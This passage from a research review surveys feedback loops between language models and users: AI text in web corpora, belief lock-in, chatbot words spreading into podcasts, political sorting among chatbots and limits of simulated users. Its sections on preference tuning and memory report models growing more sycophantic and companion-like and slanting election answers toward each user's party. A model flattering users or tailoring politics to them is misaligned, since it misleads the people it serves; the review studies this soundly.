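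Developers also filter what they collect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of machine-made text. Two crawls captured 36 of these pages, but only one appeared among the 443 million FineWeb documents from the same crawls. The paper's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters let through 3.0% of such pages. Filters did far worse with plausible text. Defective code from a tool called Poison Fountain passed the filters of a well-known code corpus 93.6% of the time. Ordinary chatbot prose is fluent, so it probably resembles this code more than it resembles the Nepenthes pages.

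Some corpus builders still rely on manual checks. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes a new collection of South Slavic web text in which 15% of the texts came from low-quality or automatically generated sites, which were then removed. The problem was much smaller in the 2021 and 2022 crawls. The researchers think text generators are the likely cause of the increase, but they didn't test this.

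Writing on the web has already become more like model output. On dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, and that constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. This is good evidence that model outputs have altered the text developers collect, but it doesn't show that later models changed as a result. No public measurement isolates the effect of such web text on a deployed model.

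Experiments with deliberate reuse have produced different results from the collapse simulations. *BeyondWeb* (2025) compared models trained on natural web text with models trained partly on synthetic text written for the purpose. Natural text gave an average accuracy of 46.2% across a set of tests. The best synthetic text raised this to 50.4%, while repeating half of the natural text lowered it to 45.5%. Well-chosen model output can therefore be better training material than more of the same human text, at least over one generation and on the skills those tests cover. These results provide little evidence about model output that accumulates on the web without such design.

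The distribution of one phrase suggests that model outputs may reach other models more through fine-tuning data than through web text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) had various language models write texts comparable to a standard collection of human-written English. The phrase "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million words in the models' texts and never in the human collection. It was common in fine-tuned models from several companies but rare or absent in base models, which have learned mainly from web text. If the phrase had spread chiefly through the web, base models should have used it often. The researchers suggest instead that models picked it up when companies fine-tuned them on text from other models. One company's models would then influence another's, but this would create a feedback loop only if a company's own text returned to its training data. Fine-tuning on similar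 human preferences could also have produced the phrase in each model separately.

The base models in that study were trained on older crawls. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 11% of pages contained AI text in January 2025, less than half the share in August 2026, so newer base models may differ. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on a recent crawl, one of them without the AI-written pages. This test would be imperfect because detectors miss many AI-written pages, and removing the ones they catch would also remove a disproportionate number of small commercial sites.

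## How users change, and which model they choose

Models affect later training data directly when their text is reused, and they can also affect it through their users in two ways. A model may change what its users believe or how they talk, and a later model may learn from the changed users. Or users may stay the same but choose the model that suits them, so that each model learns from a different group of users.

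### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, liken the first path to an echo chamber. A language model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to its users, and learns them again from the users it has influenced. They fear this could end in lock-in, in which one set of beliefs becomes so dominant and firmly held that contrary evidence no longer shifts it, even if the beliefs are false.

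Their mathematical model has N agents, consisting of one AI and N − 1 human users, who try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user takes a noisy measurement and combines it with earlier ones and with the AI's reported estimate. The AI combines the users' estimates and reports the result to everyone. Users don't talk to each other. Two trust values set the weights:

- λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user, which stands for how strongly it learns from user preferences.
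- λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI.

A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight.

The trouble is that each side treats the other's report as independent evidence. Part of what the AI tells a user is that user's own earlier estimate, so the user counts it twice, and the AI then learns from the inflated confidence. Suppose the AI holds one unit of confidence. It adds λ₂ units to each of the N − 1 users, and the AI takes back λ₁ times each of those. After one round trip, the original unit has become

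(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone converges on the true value as measurements accumulate. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while the real evidence grows only steadily, so the group's early beliefs outweigh later measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is then certain to miss the true value.

With N = 101, a trust of 0.1 in each direction gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. After ten round trips, an echo shrinks to 12% of its original size if both trust values are 0.09 (a product of 0.81), but grows to nearly seven times that size if both are 0.11 (a product of 1.21).

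Whether a chatbot with millions of users crosses the threshold depends on how λ₁ changes with the number of users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' opinions, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product reduces to λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, however many users there are. Training on ratings is probably closer to averaging, since the usual loss function is an average over examples. The model also leaves out forces that Qiu and colleagues expect to work against lock-in, such as fact-checking by users and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

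They also simulated the process with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each agent held a written opinion on one of four questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert authority, which read all 100 opinions and combined them into a single statement. The agents consulted it and revised their opinions according to an assigned level of trust. A larger model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. The opinions on all four questions ended up clustered around 0.1 or 0.9. Those on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg started in two camps, averaging near 0.5, and finished near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

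The agents' movement to an extreme is more informative than their agreement, because a hundred agents who defer to one source will come to agree even if that source never reads their opinions. The agents also received no new evidence during the simulation, so they had no way to discover that the group was wrong. The authority received the group's opinions through its context window, so the experiment doesn't test whether retraining would carry those opinions from one model to the next.

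### A test on a year of conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in 837,989 WildChat conversations, which came from 167,062 users over 12 months. Researchers also use WildChat as a source of conversations to replay. If a feedback loop was narrowing people's ideas, users' messages should have become less varied over time, and more quickly whenever a model version trained on newer human data came out.

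To measure variety, they had a language model list the concepts in each conversation and then grouped the concepts into a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broad families near the trunk. Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes random pairs of concepts and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch, the diversity is

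1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

In a tree of a million concepts, if the smallest branch containing both members of every pair is the whole tree, T/B is 1 and diversity is 1. If that branch has 1,000 concepts for every pair, T/B is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0.

The measure is very sensitive to repetition. If a single concept accounts for a tenth of all mentions and the rest are unrelated, one pair in a hundred is identical, the average of T/B is about 10,000, and diversity falls from 1 to 0.33. This matters in practice because measured diversity for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell over the year, but rose when the researchers removed messages that looked like templates.

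The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on value-related concepts. The rise with GPT-3.5 Turbo counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, which predicts a decline everywhere.

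The second analysis tested whether the trend in diversity changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. It used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, and tests whether the slope changes abruptly where they meet. An abrupt change on the day of the switch suggests that the switch caused it, because most other influences, such as a shift in who uses the site, should change the slope gradually. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three switches with enough data. But for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, only two of six versions of the measure showed a significant decline, and one pointed upwards.

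A kink in the total could also appear if different people started using the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how each version switch affected the diversity of the same person's messages, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were significant, and one was practically zero (p = 0.98). Their agreement in sign is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be, because the estimates come from much the same messages.

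### Whether the new versions had learned from similar users

We can read these kinks as a feedback loop only if we assume that each new version had learned from people like those on WildChat. Qiu and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI trained on the WildChat conversations themselves, and they argue that it doesn't matter whether it did, as long as WildChat's traffic is distributed much like GPT use in general.

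There are two reasons to doubt this. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations, about 12% of the total, because they began the same way as more than 75 others. Most came from people using the site to give their own software free access to the model. Seegmiller and Preum's comparison of WildChat prompts also found that prompts from different places had very little in common, so a site whose users came from a different mix of countries than ChatGPT's would receive quite different prompts.

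Timing is another difficulty. Judging by the dates in their names, the first two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions were about 15 weeks apart. In that time, the March version would have had to influence its users, and OpenAI would have had to collect their new messages and train on them. Earlier versions could also have influenced users, but the analysis can't separate that effect from the March version's.

A perfect match between the two groups of users would show only that the new versions could have learned from similar people. It would not show that they did, or that this learning caused the kink in the variety of users' messages. A new version also answers differently from the first day, so it could produce the same kink without training on any recent user data. For example, if it understands requests better, people may stop rephrasing them, and the variety of their messages may change immediately.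 To isolate the feedback loop, a company would have to give comparable users two versions that differ only in whether they were trained on recent users' data.

Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and write that they aren't certain why the drops occur. The WildChat analysis offers moderate evidence that a new model version changes what people write about, but almost no direct evidence that the change came from what the model learned from earlier users.

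### Model words in human speech

Changes in vocabulary are easier to track than changes in belief, because words can be counted and some are strongly associated with chatbots. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news writing from 2020–2021 with that from 2023–2024. Words that AI overuses became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their use rose by 15.1%, while the use of comparable ordinary words fell by 4.5%. But chatbots may have drafted some of the articles, so the rise may not reflect a change in journalists' own vocabulary.

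Speech avoids part of this problem. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" became more common in both the abstracts and the talks of machine learning conferences, though speakers often prepare talks from a written text. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, instead studied 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from 17 science and technology podcasts. As a group, 20 words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms barely changed. Individually, five of the words rose significantly and two, "crucial" and "realm", fell significantly. Comparing the two periods couldn't establish the cause.

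The strongest evidence is in the 2026 revision of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. The researchers estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose use had closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The share was roughly 30% above the estimate in business and education podcasts, and slightly below it in sports podcasts.

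Other words followed a similar pattern. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared at earlier dates, they found no such rise, which makes it unlikely that ChatGPT had picked up words that were already spreading.

A randomised experiment with 496 people supports the view that chatbots directly influence their users' word choice. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". They then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment lasted a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

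In the podcasts, use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped below the level expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated. The drop came as the public learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing and as OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o for free users. Speakers may have started avoiding the word, or they may have encountered it less often. A forecast based on the first 18 months would have been wrong about the direction of the change.

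### Whether the changed language returns to a model

None of these studies shows that changes in human speech have altered a later model, though Yakura and colleagues argue that they could. Human text is supposed to keep models from drifting when they train partly on their own output. The researchers suggest that if people have begun to talk like models, their text is no longer independent enough to do this. They didn't train a model on podcasts from before and after the change, which would be one way to test the idea.

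Hardt's recursion for mixed training data gives a sense of how much the anchor might weaken. With a human share of h, each round multiplies a model's deviation from human text by 1 − h. If people copy a share c of that deviation, the factor becomes

1 − h(1 − c)

With 10% human text, the deviation shrinks to a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds if people copy none of it, and in 28 rounds if they copy a fifth. It stops shrinking only if people copy all of it. This calculation assumes that people stop copying the deviation as soon as the model changes. Nobody has estimated what fraction a real population copies.

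"Delve" may have completed a different feedback loop. When asked to edit text, later GPT models use the word less than people do. If OpenAI trained the habit out because people had complained about it, the feedback changed the model through staff decisions, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o. Yakura and colleagues infer this reaction from the models' output, so the reason for the decline is still a guess.

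### Political sorting among chatbots

Users can also influence a model by choosing whether to use it, even if their own views don't change. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which Democrats and Republicans choose different models, each model learns from its own users' feedback, and the growing differences between the models attract still more one-sided audiences.

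The evidence for the first step comes from an experiment, which the group reported separately, in which 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task with payment for accurate answers. In 71% of cases, participants returned to a model they had preferred before, which could reflect habit or a stable judgement of quality.

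Similar sorting has appeared in deployment. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1.67 million fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The companies' reputations may explain this as much as the answers do. In an accompanying survey experiment, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them.

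For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues simulated the feedback. They fine-tuned two copies of the same open model on 500 survey questions, one with feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other with the proportions reversed. The simulated users ranked the model's candidate answers by how popular each was with real survey respondents from their party.

The two copies of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers 40.9% of the time on 160 new questions that divide the parties. The figure was 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs of each model, the average difference went in the expected political direction. Qwen's copies still differed on 39.8% of questions when training had left out the topic, so the feedback had changed more than memorised answers. The difference carried over to new topics less consistently in the other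 two models.

The researchers designed the experiment as a stress test, so these percentages are much larger than one should expect from current products. If two models compete for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 19.9-point gap in choice splits each model's audience about 60% to 40% by party, far from 90% to 10%. The simulated users also exaggerated party unity. If 55% of Democrats favoured one answer and 45% another, every simulated Democrat preferred the first. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

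Pooling the feedback largely prevented the split. In single runs with an even smaller version of Qwen, the copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience. The figure fell to 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and to 3.8% when all of it did. The two copies then had politically identical audiences, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough estimate of the disagreement caused by random variation in training. A company could pool feedback across its own models fairly easily, but rival companies with different audiences would have to share data or agree on a common reference set.

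### When small differences grow

No experiment has run the whole process, so Törnberg and colleagues connected the two steps in an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple agents follow fixed rules. It has 5,000 users and four AI models, all with positions between −1 (left) and +1 (right). Users tend to choose models close to their own position, and a parameter α sets how strongly political fit affects that choice. If z is a model's position and f the average feedback from its current users, its next position is

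z + η(f − z) − kz

η is how strongly a model responds to its users, and k is how strongly the developer pulls it back to neutral. In the main simulation (α = 4, η = 0.05, k = 0.01), small initial differences between the models grew, and the models nearly always kept their original left-to-right order. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each model learned from random users, the differences largely disappeared.

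The outcome depends heavily on α, as a rough calculation from these equations shows. The simulated users are on average about 0.41 from the centre. While the models are still close together, a model at position z attracts users whose average position is about 0.41αz. Substituting this for f, each round multiplies z by

1 − η − k + 0.41αη

This is about 1.02 when α = 4, so differences grow, and about 0.98 when α = 2, so they shrink. Differences stay the same size when α is near 2.9.

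The experiment with people doesn't determine which value of α is right. A 19.9-point gap could mean that users care moderately about a large political difference between the models, or a great deal about a small one. Under these two assumptions, Törnberg and colleagues obtained an α of 2.02 or 4.03 from that gap, and 1.03 or 2.07 from the 10.3-point gap. Only 4.03 exceeds the break-even point at the main settings. The researchers also show that growth is more likely when users tend to return to the same model, so lower values don't rule it out. They conclude that fragmentation is possible but not inevitable.

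No one has tested the third step, in which users respond to the differences that feedback has produced. The experiment with people used existing AI systems, and nobody has asked people to choose between the two fine-tuned copies. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer because it used bots designed to lean left or right. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberal participants, and the right-leaning one by 64.2% of conservatives. People can therefore choose a bot by its political slant when that slant is built in deliberately, but differences that come from feedback may be harder to notice.

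Deployed models already differ in political slant, but this alone is not evidence of a feedback loop. In tests reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's responses contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested. But Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" chatbot, so its developer's intentions could explain both its answers and its audience. Evidence of a feedback loop would have to show that models move further apart as their audiences do, and that they move less when developers pool the feedback.

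### Different answers from the same model

A company can also serve a divided public with one model that adapts to each user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit whoever seems to be asking. A model that looks left-leaning in such a test may therefore answer a conservative user differently.

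The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) provides evidence from real accounts. Just before the US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users asked the same election questions with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting. These results are preliminary, and the effect is small.

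Such adaptation could keep users from leaving for a chatbot they find more agreeable, which would reduce the pressure on rival models to diverge. It needs no retraining, because memory adds the user's earlier conversations to the context window. It forms a feedback loop only if the model's earlier answers changed what users said, rather than users simply revealing the politics they already had. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to receive answers with different slants and tracking the memories saved in their accounts over the following months.

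## How far simulated users behave like people

Several of the loops described so far depended on software to play the user, including those with Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbot, Kongsilp's nightly learner and Törnberg and colleagues' partisan audiences. How far their results apply to deployment depends on whether people would have reacted the same way.

### How a simulated user works

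Simulated users are attractive mainly because they cost less than real ones. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) put the cost of a maths tutoring conversation at $5.33 with a paid participant and $0.09 with a simulated one. The real conversations also took more than 20 minutes each. A simulation can cover a year of use and explore harms that would be unethical to inflict on people, such as a chatbot encouraging drug use. Checks on the method came later, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce.

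The simplest simulated user is a language model with a prompt. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, told GPT-4o that it was a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a description of a case, and instructed it to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms. A program then relayed messages between this "patient" and the chatbot until the patient answered the study's questions.

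A profile makes the simulator's role more specific. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o read a real person's conversation and extract what the person knew and how they wrote, including their grammar, message length and how often they asked for clarification. They then added this profile to the simulator's prompt.

Another way to simulate users is to fine-tune a model on the user's side of real conversations. This can help because, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), models trained as assistants go along with a conversation when it drifts and have trouble ending it, whereas people tend to stick to their original goal.

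### What people preferred

The most detailed comparison of simulated and real users comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated answers from 21 language models for a dataset called PRISM. The researchers used those ratings to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Two years after the first study, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models:

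- *Base*: Llama as Meta released it.
- *Pooled*: Llama fine-tuned on everyone's ratings.
- *Personal*: Llama fine-tuned on the same ratings, with an additional input that represented each person's own preferences.
- *Prompted*: Llama without the new fine-tuning, but with a description of the person in its system prompt.

Participants didn't know which model was which. They held separate conversations about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they sent one opening message to all four models, chose the best reply, continued with all four for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated them.

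On a 100-point scale, people rated the personal model 5.8 points above the base model, the pooled model 4.3 points above it, and the prompted model 3.6 points below it. Most of the personal model's gain therefore came from training on human ratings in general, and only about 1.5 points came from tailoring the model to the individual.

GPT-5.4 scored the models' answers for several traits. Preference tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking by 0.63 points on ten-point scales. Relationship-seeking means writing as a companion instead of a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. The tuned models' answers were also longer and 0.46 points more specific.

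People gave higher ratings to answers with more of these traits. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, compared with 1.11 for relationship-seeking and 4.88 for specificity. Multiplying each value by how much that trait increased gives about 1.1 points for sycophancy, 0.7 for relationship-seeking and 2.2 for specificity. These are correlations, but they suggest that specificity contributed more than sycophancy to the tuned models' popularity.

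Kirk and colleagues see this as evidence of a feedback loop in which training amplifies whatever people reward. Their experiment covers only part of one pass through that loop, because the original ratings were of other models' answers and nobody trained a further model on the new ratings.

### The same experiment with simulated participants

The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, stated values and own description of how AI should behave. In one condition, it ranked the models after reading the real person's four conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

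The researchers converted all the rankings into one strength score per model. The simulated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. But the correlations are based on only four models, and the simulation that used the real conversations swapped the top two.

Predicting what a particular person would prefer was much harder. The measure here is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose a person ranks four models A, B, C, D, and the simulated counterpart ranks them B, A, D, C. Four models make six pairs. The rankings disagree on two pairs, A–B and C–D, and agree on the other four, so

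tau = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random ones average 0.

The average was 0.22 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.11 when it held its own conversations. People aren't perfectly consistent either, so the researchers also compared each person's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings, which gave 0.57. Ignoring ties, the three values correspond to agreement on about 61%, 56% and 79% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

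A simulation can match individuals poorly and still get the average right, because errors in different directions cancel out over 1,855 trials, but errors that all the simulated users share remain. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in 7.2%, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. The researchers had randomised the order, so this bias didn't favour any model, but it could have decided the result if the order had been fixed.

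The simulated participants also wrote differently from people. On a ten-point scale for sycophancy towards the chatbot, they averaged 3.41, compared with 1.18 for people. On a ten-point scale for naturalness, they averaged 2.27, compared with 7.28 for people. They favoured subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while only people raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and recent news. Their conversations were also far more alike than real people's, especially on emotional wellbeing.

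The chatbots responded to simulated users with more sycophancy, scoring 0.41 points higher than in real conversations. That increase is nearly as large as the one from preference tuning. A developer who tested an old model on real users and a new one on simulated users could easily mistake the effect of changing users for a change in the model.

### How user and model affect each other

The most important comparison for feedback loops is how user and model influence each other during a conversation. Kirk and colleagues took conversations with at least three user messages and had the grader score every turn. They tested whether one side's score predicted the other side's next score, after accounting for the other side's previous score. A positive coefficient means a rise on one side tends to precede a rise on the other.

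| Effect on the next turn | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Model's relationship-seeking on the user's | 0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| User's relationship-seeking on the model's | 0.139 | −0.084 |
| Model's sycophancy on the user's | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| User's sycophancy on the model's | 0.151 | −0.084 |

When the users were people, user and model raised each other's relationship-seeking. Simulated users began with a high level of relationship-seeking and kept it up whatever the model wrote. Their effect on the model was also reversed, so the model's relationship-seeking gradually fell. A researcher who had only the simulation would conclude that relationship-seeking in such conversations declines on its own.

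For sycophancy, the simulation did reproduce the model's effect on the user, so it did not get every reaction wrong.

The human effects are small. The product of 0.074 and 0.139 is about 0.01, so an increase in a user's relationship-seeking comes back through the model at about a hundredth of its original size. These two effects alone couldn't make a conversation escalate indefinitely. They may not be entirely causal, since a conversation that turns to a painful subject could raise both scores.

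Researchers often simulate users by giving GPT-4o a simple profile, but better methods exist. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trained a small model to write replies that are hard to tell from a real person's, and tested them on 360 people. The training made the replies more human-like, but the paper still calls user simulation difficult. Using a more capable model doesn't reliably make the simulation more realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. The best, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-5 scored 72.4, about the same as the much smaller GPT-4o mini. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

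### Tasks with tools and medical questions

When users have a task to complete, researchers can check whether simulation makes the AI system look better or worse than it is with people. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people do 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service simulation that Kongsilp used. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of the retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked which conditions might be relevant and what kind of care to seek. Some participants had a chatbot to help, and simulated patients later used the same chatbots.

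| Comparison | Success with people | Success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: airline and retail tasks | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |
| Seshadri and colleagues: retail tasks, US participants | 45.2% | 50% |
| Bean and colleagues: naming a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Bean and colleagues: choosing the right care | under 44.2% | 57.3% |

Simulation overstated success in every row of the table, probably because simulated users are easier to help. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulators also tended to give all the necessary details at once, which real users often don't do. Of the 30 medical conversations that Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with only part of the information the chatbot needed.

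Success rates with simulated users can be higher or lower than with people, depending on the simulator and the task. Four specialised simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study produced success rates below the human figure, which the researchers attribute to trouble following complex instructions. Seshadri and colleagues found that people succeeded on 30.8% of the hardest tasks, where simulated users had always failed. Part of that gap arises because the researchers defined the hardest tasks as those that failed in all five simulated runs, which was bound to include some that failed by bad luck. But on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, people succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

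The simulation was also more accurate for some groups than for others, which the average doesn't show. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at six levels of difficulty, from 0% to 100% simulated success, so the simulated average is exactly 50%. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time. Speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time, so the simulation overestimated their success rate by about 11 percentage points.

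Results also depend on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulation can also mislead developers about what to fix. In a sample of failed conversations, the agent was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated ones but only 24.5% of the real ones, where most failures began with the user.

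Simulated patients' results didn't predict which medical scenarios people would find difficult. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never, whereas people's results varied. Their success at naming conditions was also unrelated to people's success on the same scenarios.

Dou and colleagues report much better agreement. They compared ratings of nine chatbots from simulated and real conversations, averaged over 27 combinations of chatbot and type of task. With detailed user profiles, the rank correlation was 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents, up from 0.61 and 0.55 without them. Like Kirk and colleagues' overall ranking, these figures describe averages. The profiles also came from the same conversations that the simulation was meant to match, so these results show how well a simulator can imitate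 known users but are weaker evidence of how well it can imitate new ones.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 survey questions and had it predict the same person's answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their simulated "twins" was only 0.20. The model's accuracy was 74.8% with all the personal information and 73.4% with none.

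### Training against a simulated user

The problem is more serious when simulated users also help to train the model. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning. Each copy talked to a different simulator, and two language models judged the conversations to supply the reward. One simulator was an ordinary model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

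Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks, this assistant beat the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained version 58.1% of the time. Only the simulator differed between the two training runs, so this is strong evidence that simulated users' behaviour affects what a model learns.

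Even the better, fine-tuned simulator overstated the gain from training with the role-player. The trained assistant's score also rose in conversations with this simulator, from 60.9 to 72.9, although people noticed no improvement. Some of the measured gain may come from the judges, since the same two models supplied both the reward during training and the scores in this test.

Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't help in every setting. UserLM-8B, which also learned from WildChat users, scored 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, well below many models with ordinary prompts. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. WildChat consists of open-ended conversations, while τ-bench requires the user to follow a detailed script, so a simulator that works well on one can fail on the other.

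### The precedent of recommender systems

Researchers have faced a similar problem with systems that recommend products, films and news. Their simulations often predicted that users would see a much smaller range of content over time. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes simulations in which users became trapped in filter bubbles. In one line of work, repeated retraining also made users more alike with each cycle.

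Evidence from real platforms is more mixed. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), even large online experiments have reached opposite conclusions, and some found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) finds strong support in the literature for the idea that recommendations make users more alike, but calls filter bubbles "far more contentious".

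These two effects can go in opposite directions. Suppose one listener plays only jazz and another only folk, and a recommender introduces both to the same five genres. Each now hears a wider range of music, but their tastes have become more similar. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) cites research in which individuals explored more while total demand became concentrated on fewer items.

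A simulation's results can depend on what it assumes about users. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, modelled users who judge from their experience of one item whether they will like similar ones. These simulated users narrowed their choices even without a recommender, in line with earlier observations of real users. Adding recommendations widened each user's choices and made different users' choices more alike. If a simulation left out the natural narrowing, researchers could wrongly attribute it to the recommender.

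In Qiu and colleagues' simulation of lock-in, one small language model played every agent, so some of the movement towards extreme opinions may come from that model's own tendencies.

### Questions a simulated user can answer

Simulated users are most reliable for finding out whether something can go wrong. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in reply to a message a person could plausibly write, the failure is real even if a program wrote the message. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test medical triage chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India before release. The developers corrected unsafe behaviour by changing the prompts and the software around the model. The paper still recommends live monitoring, because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

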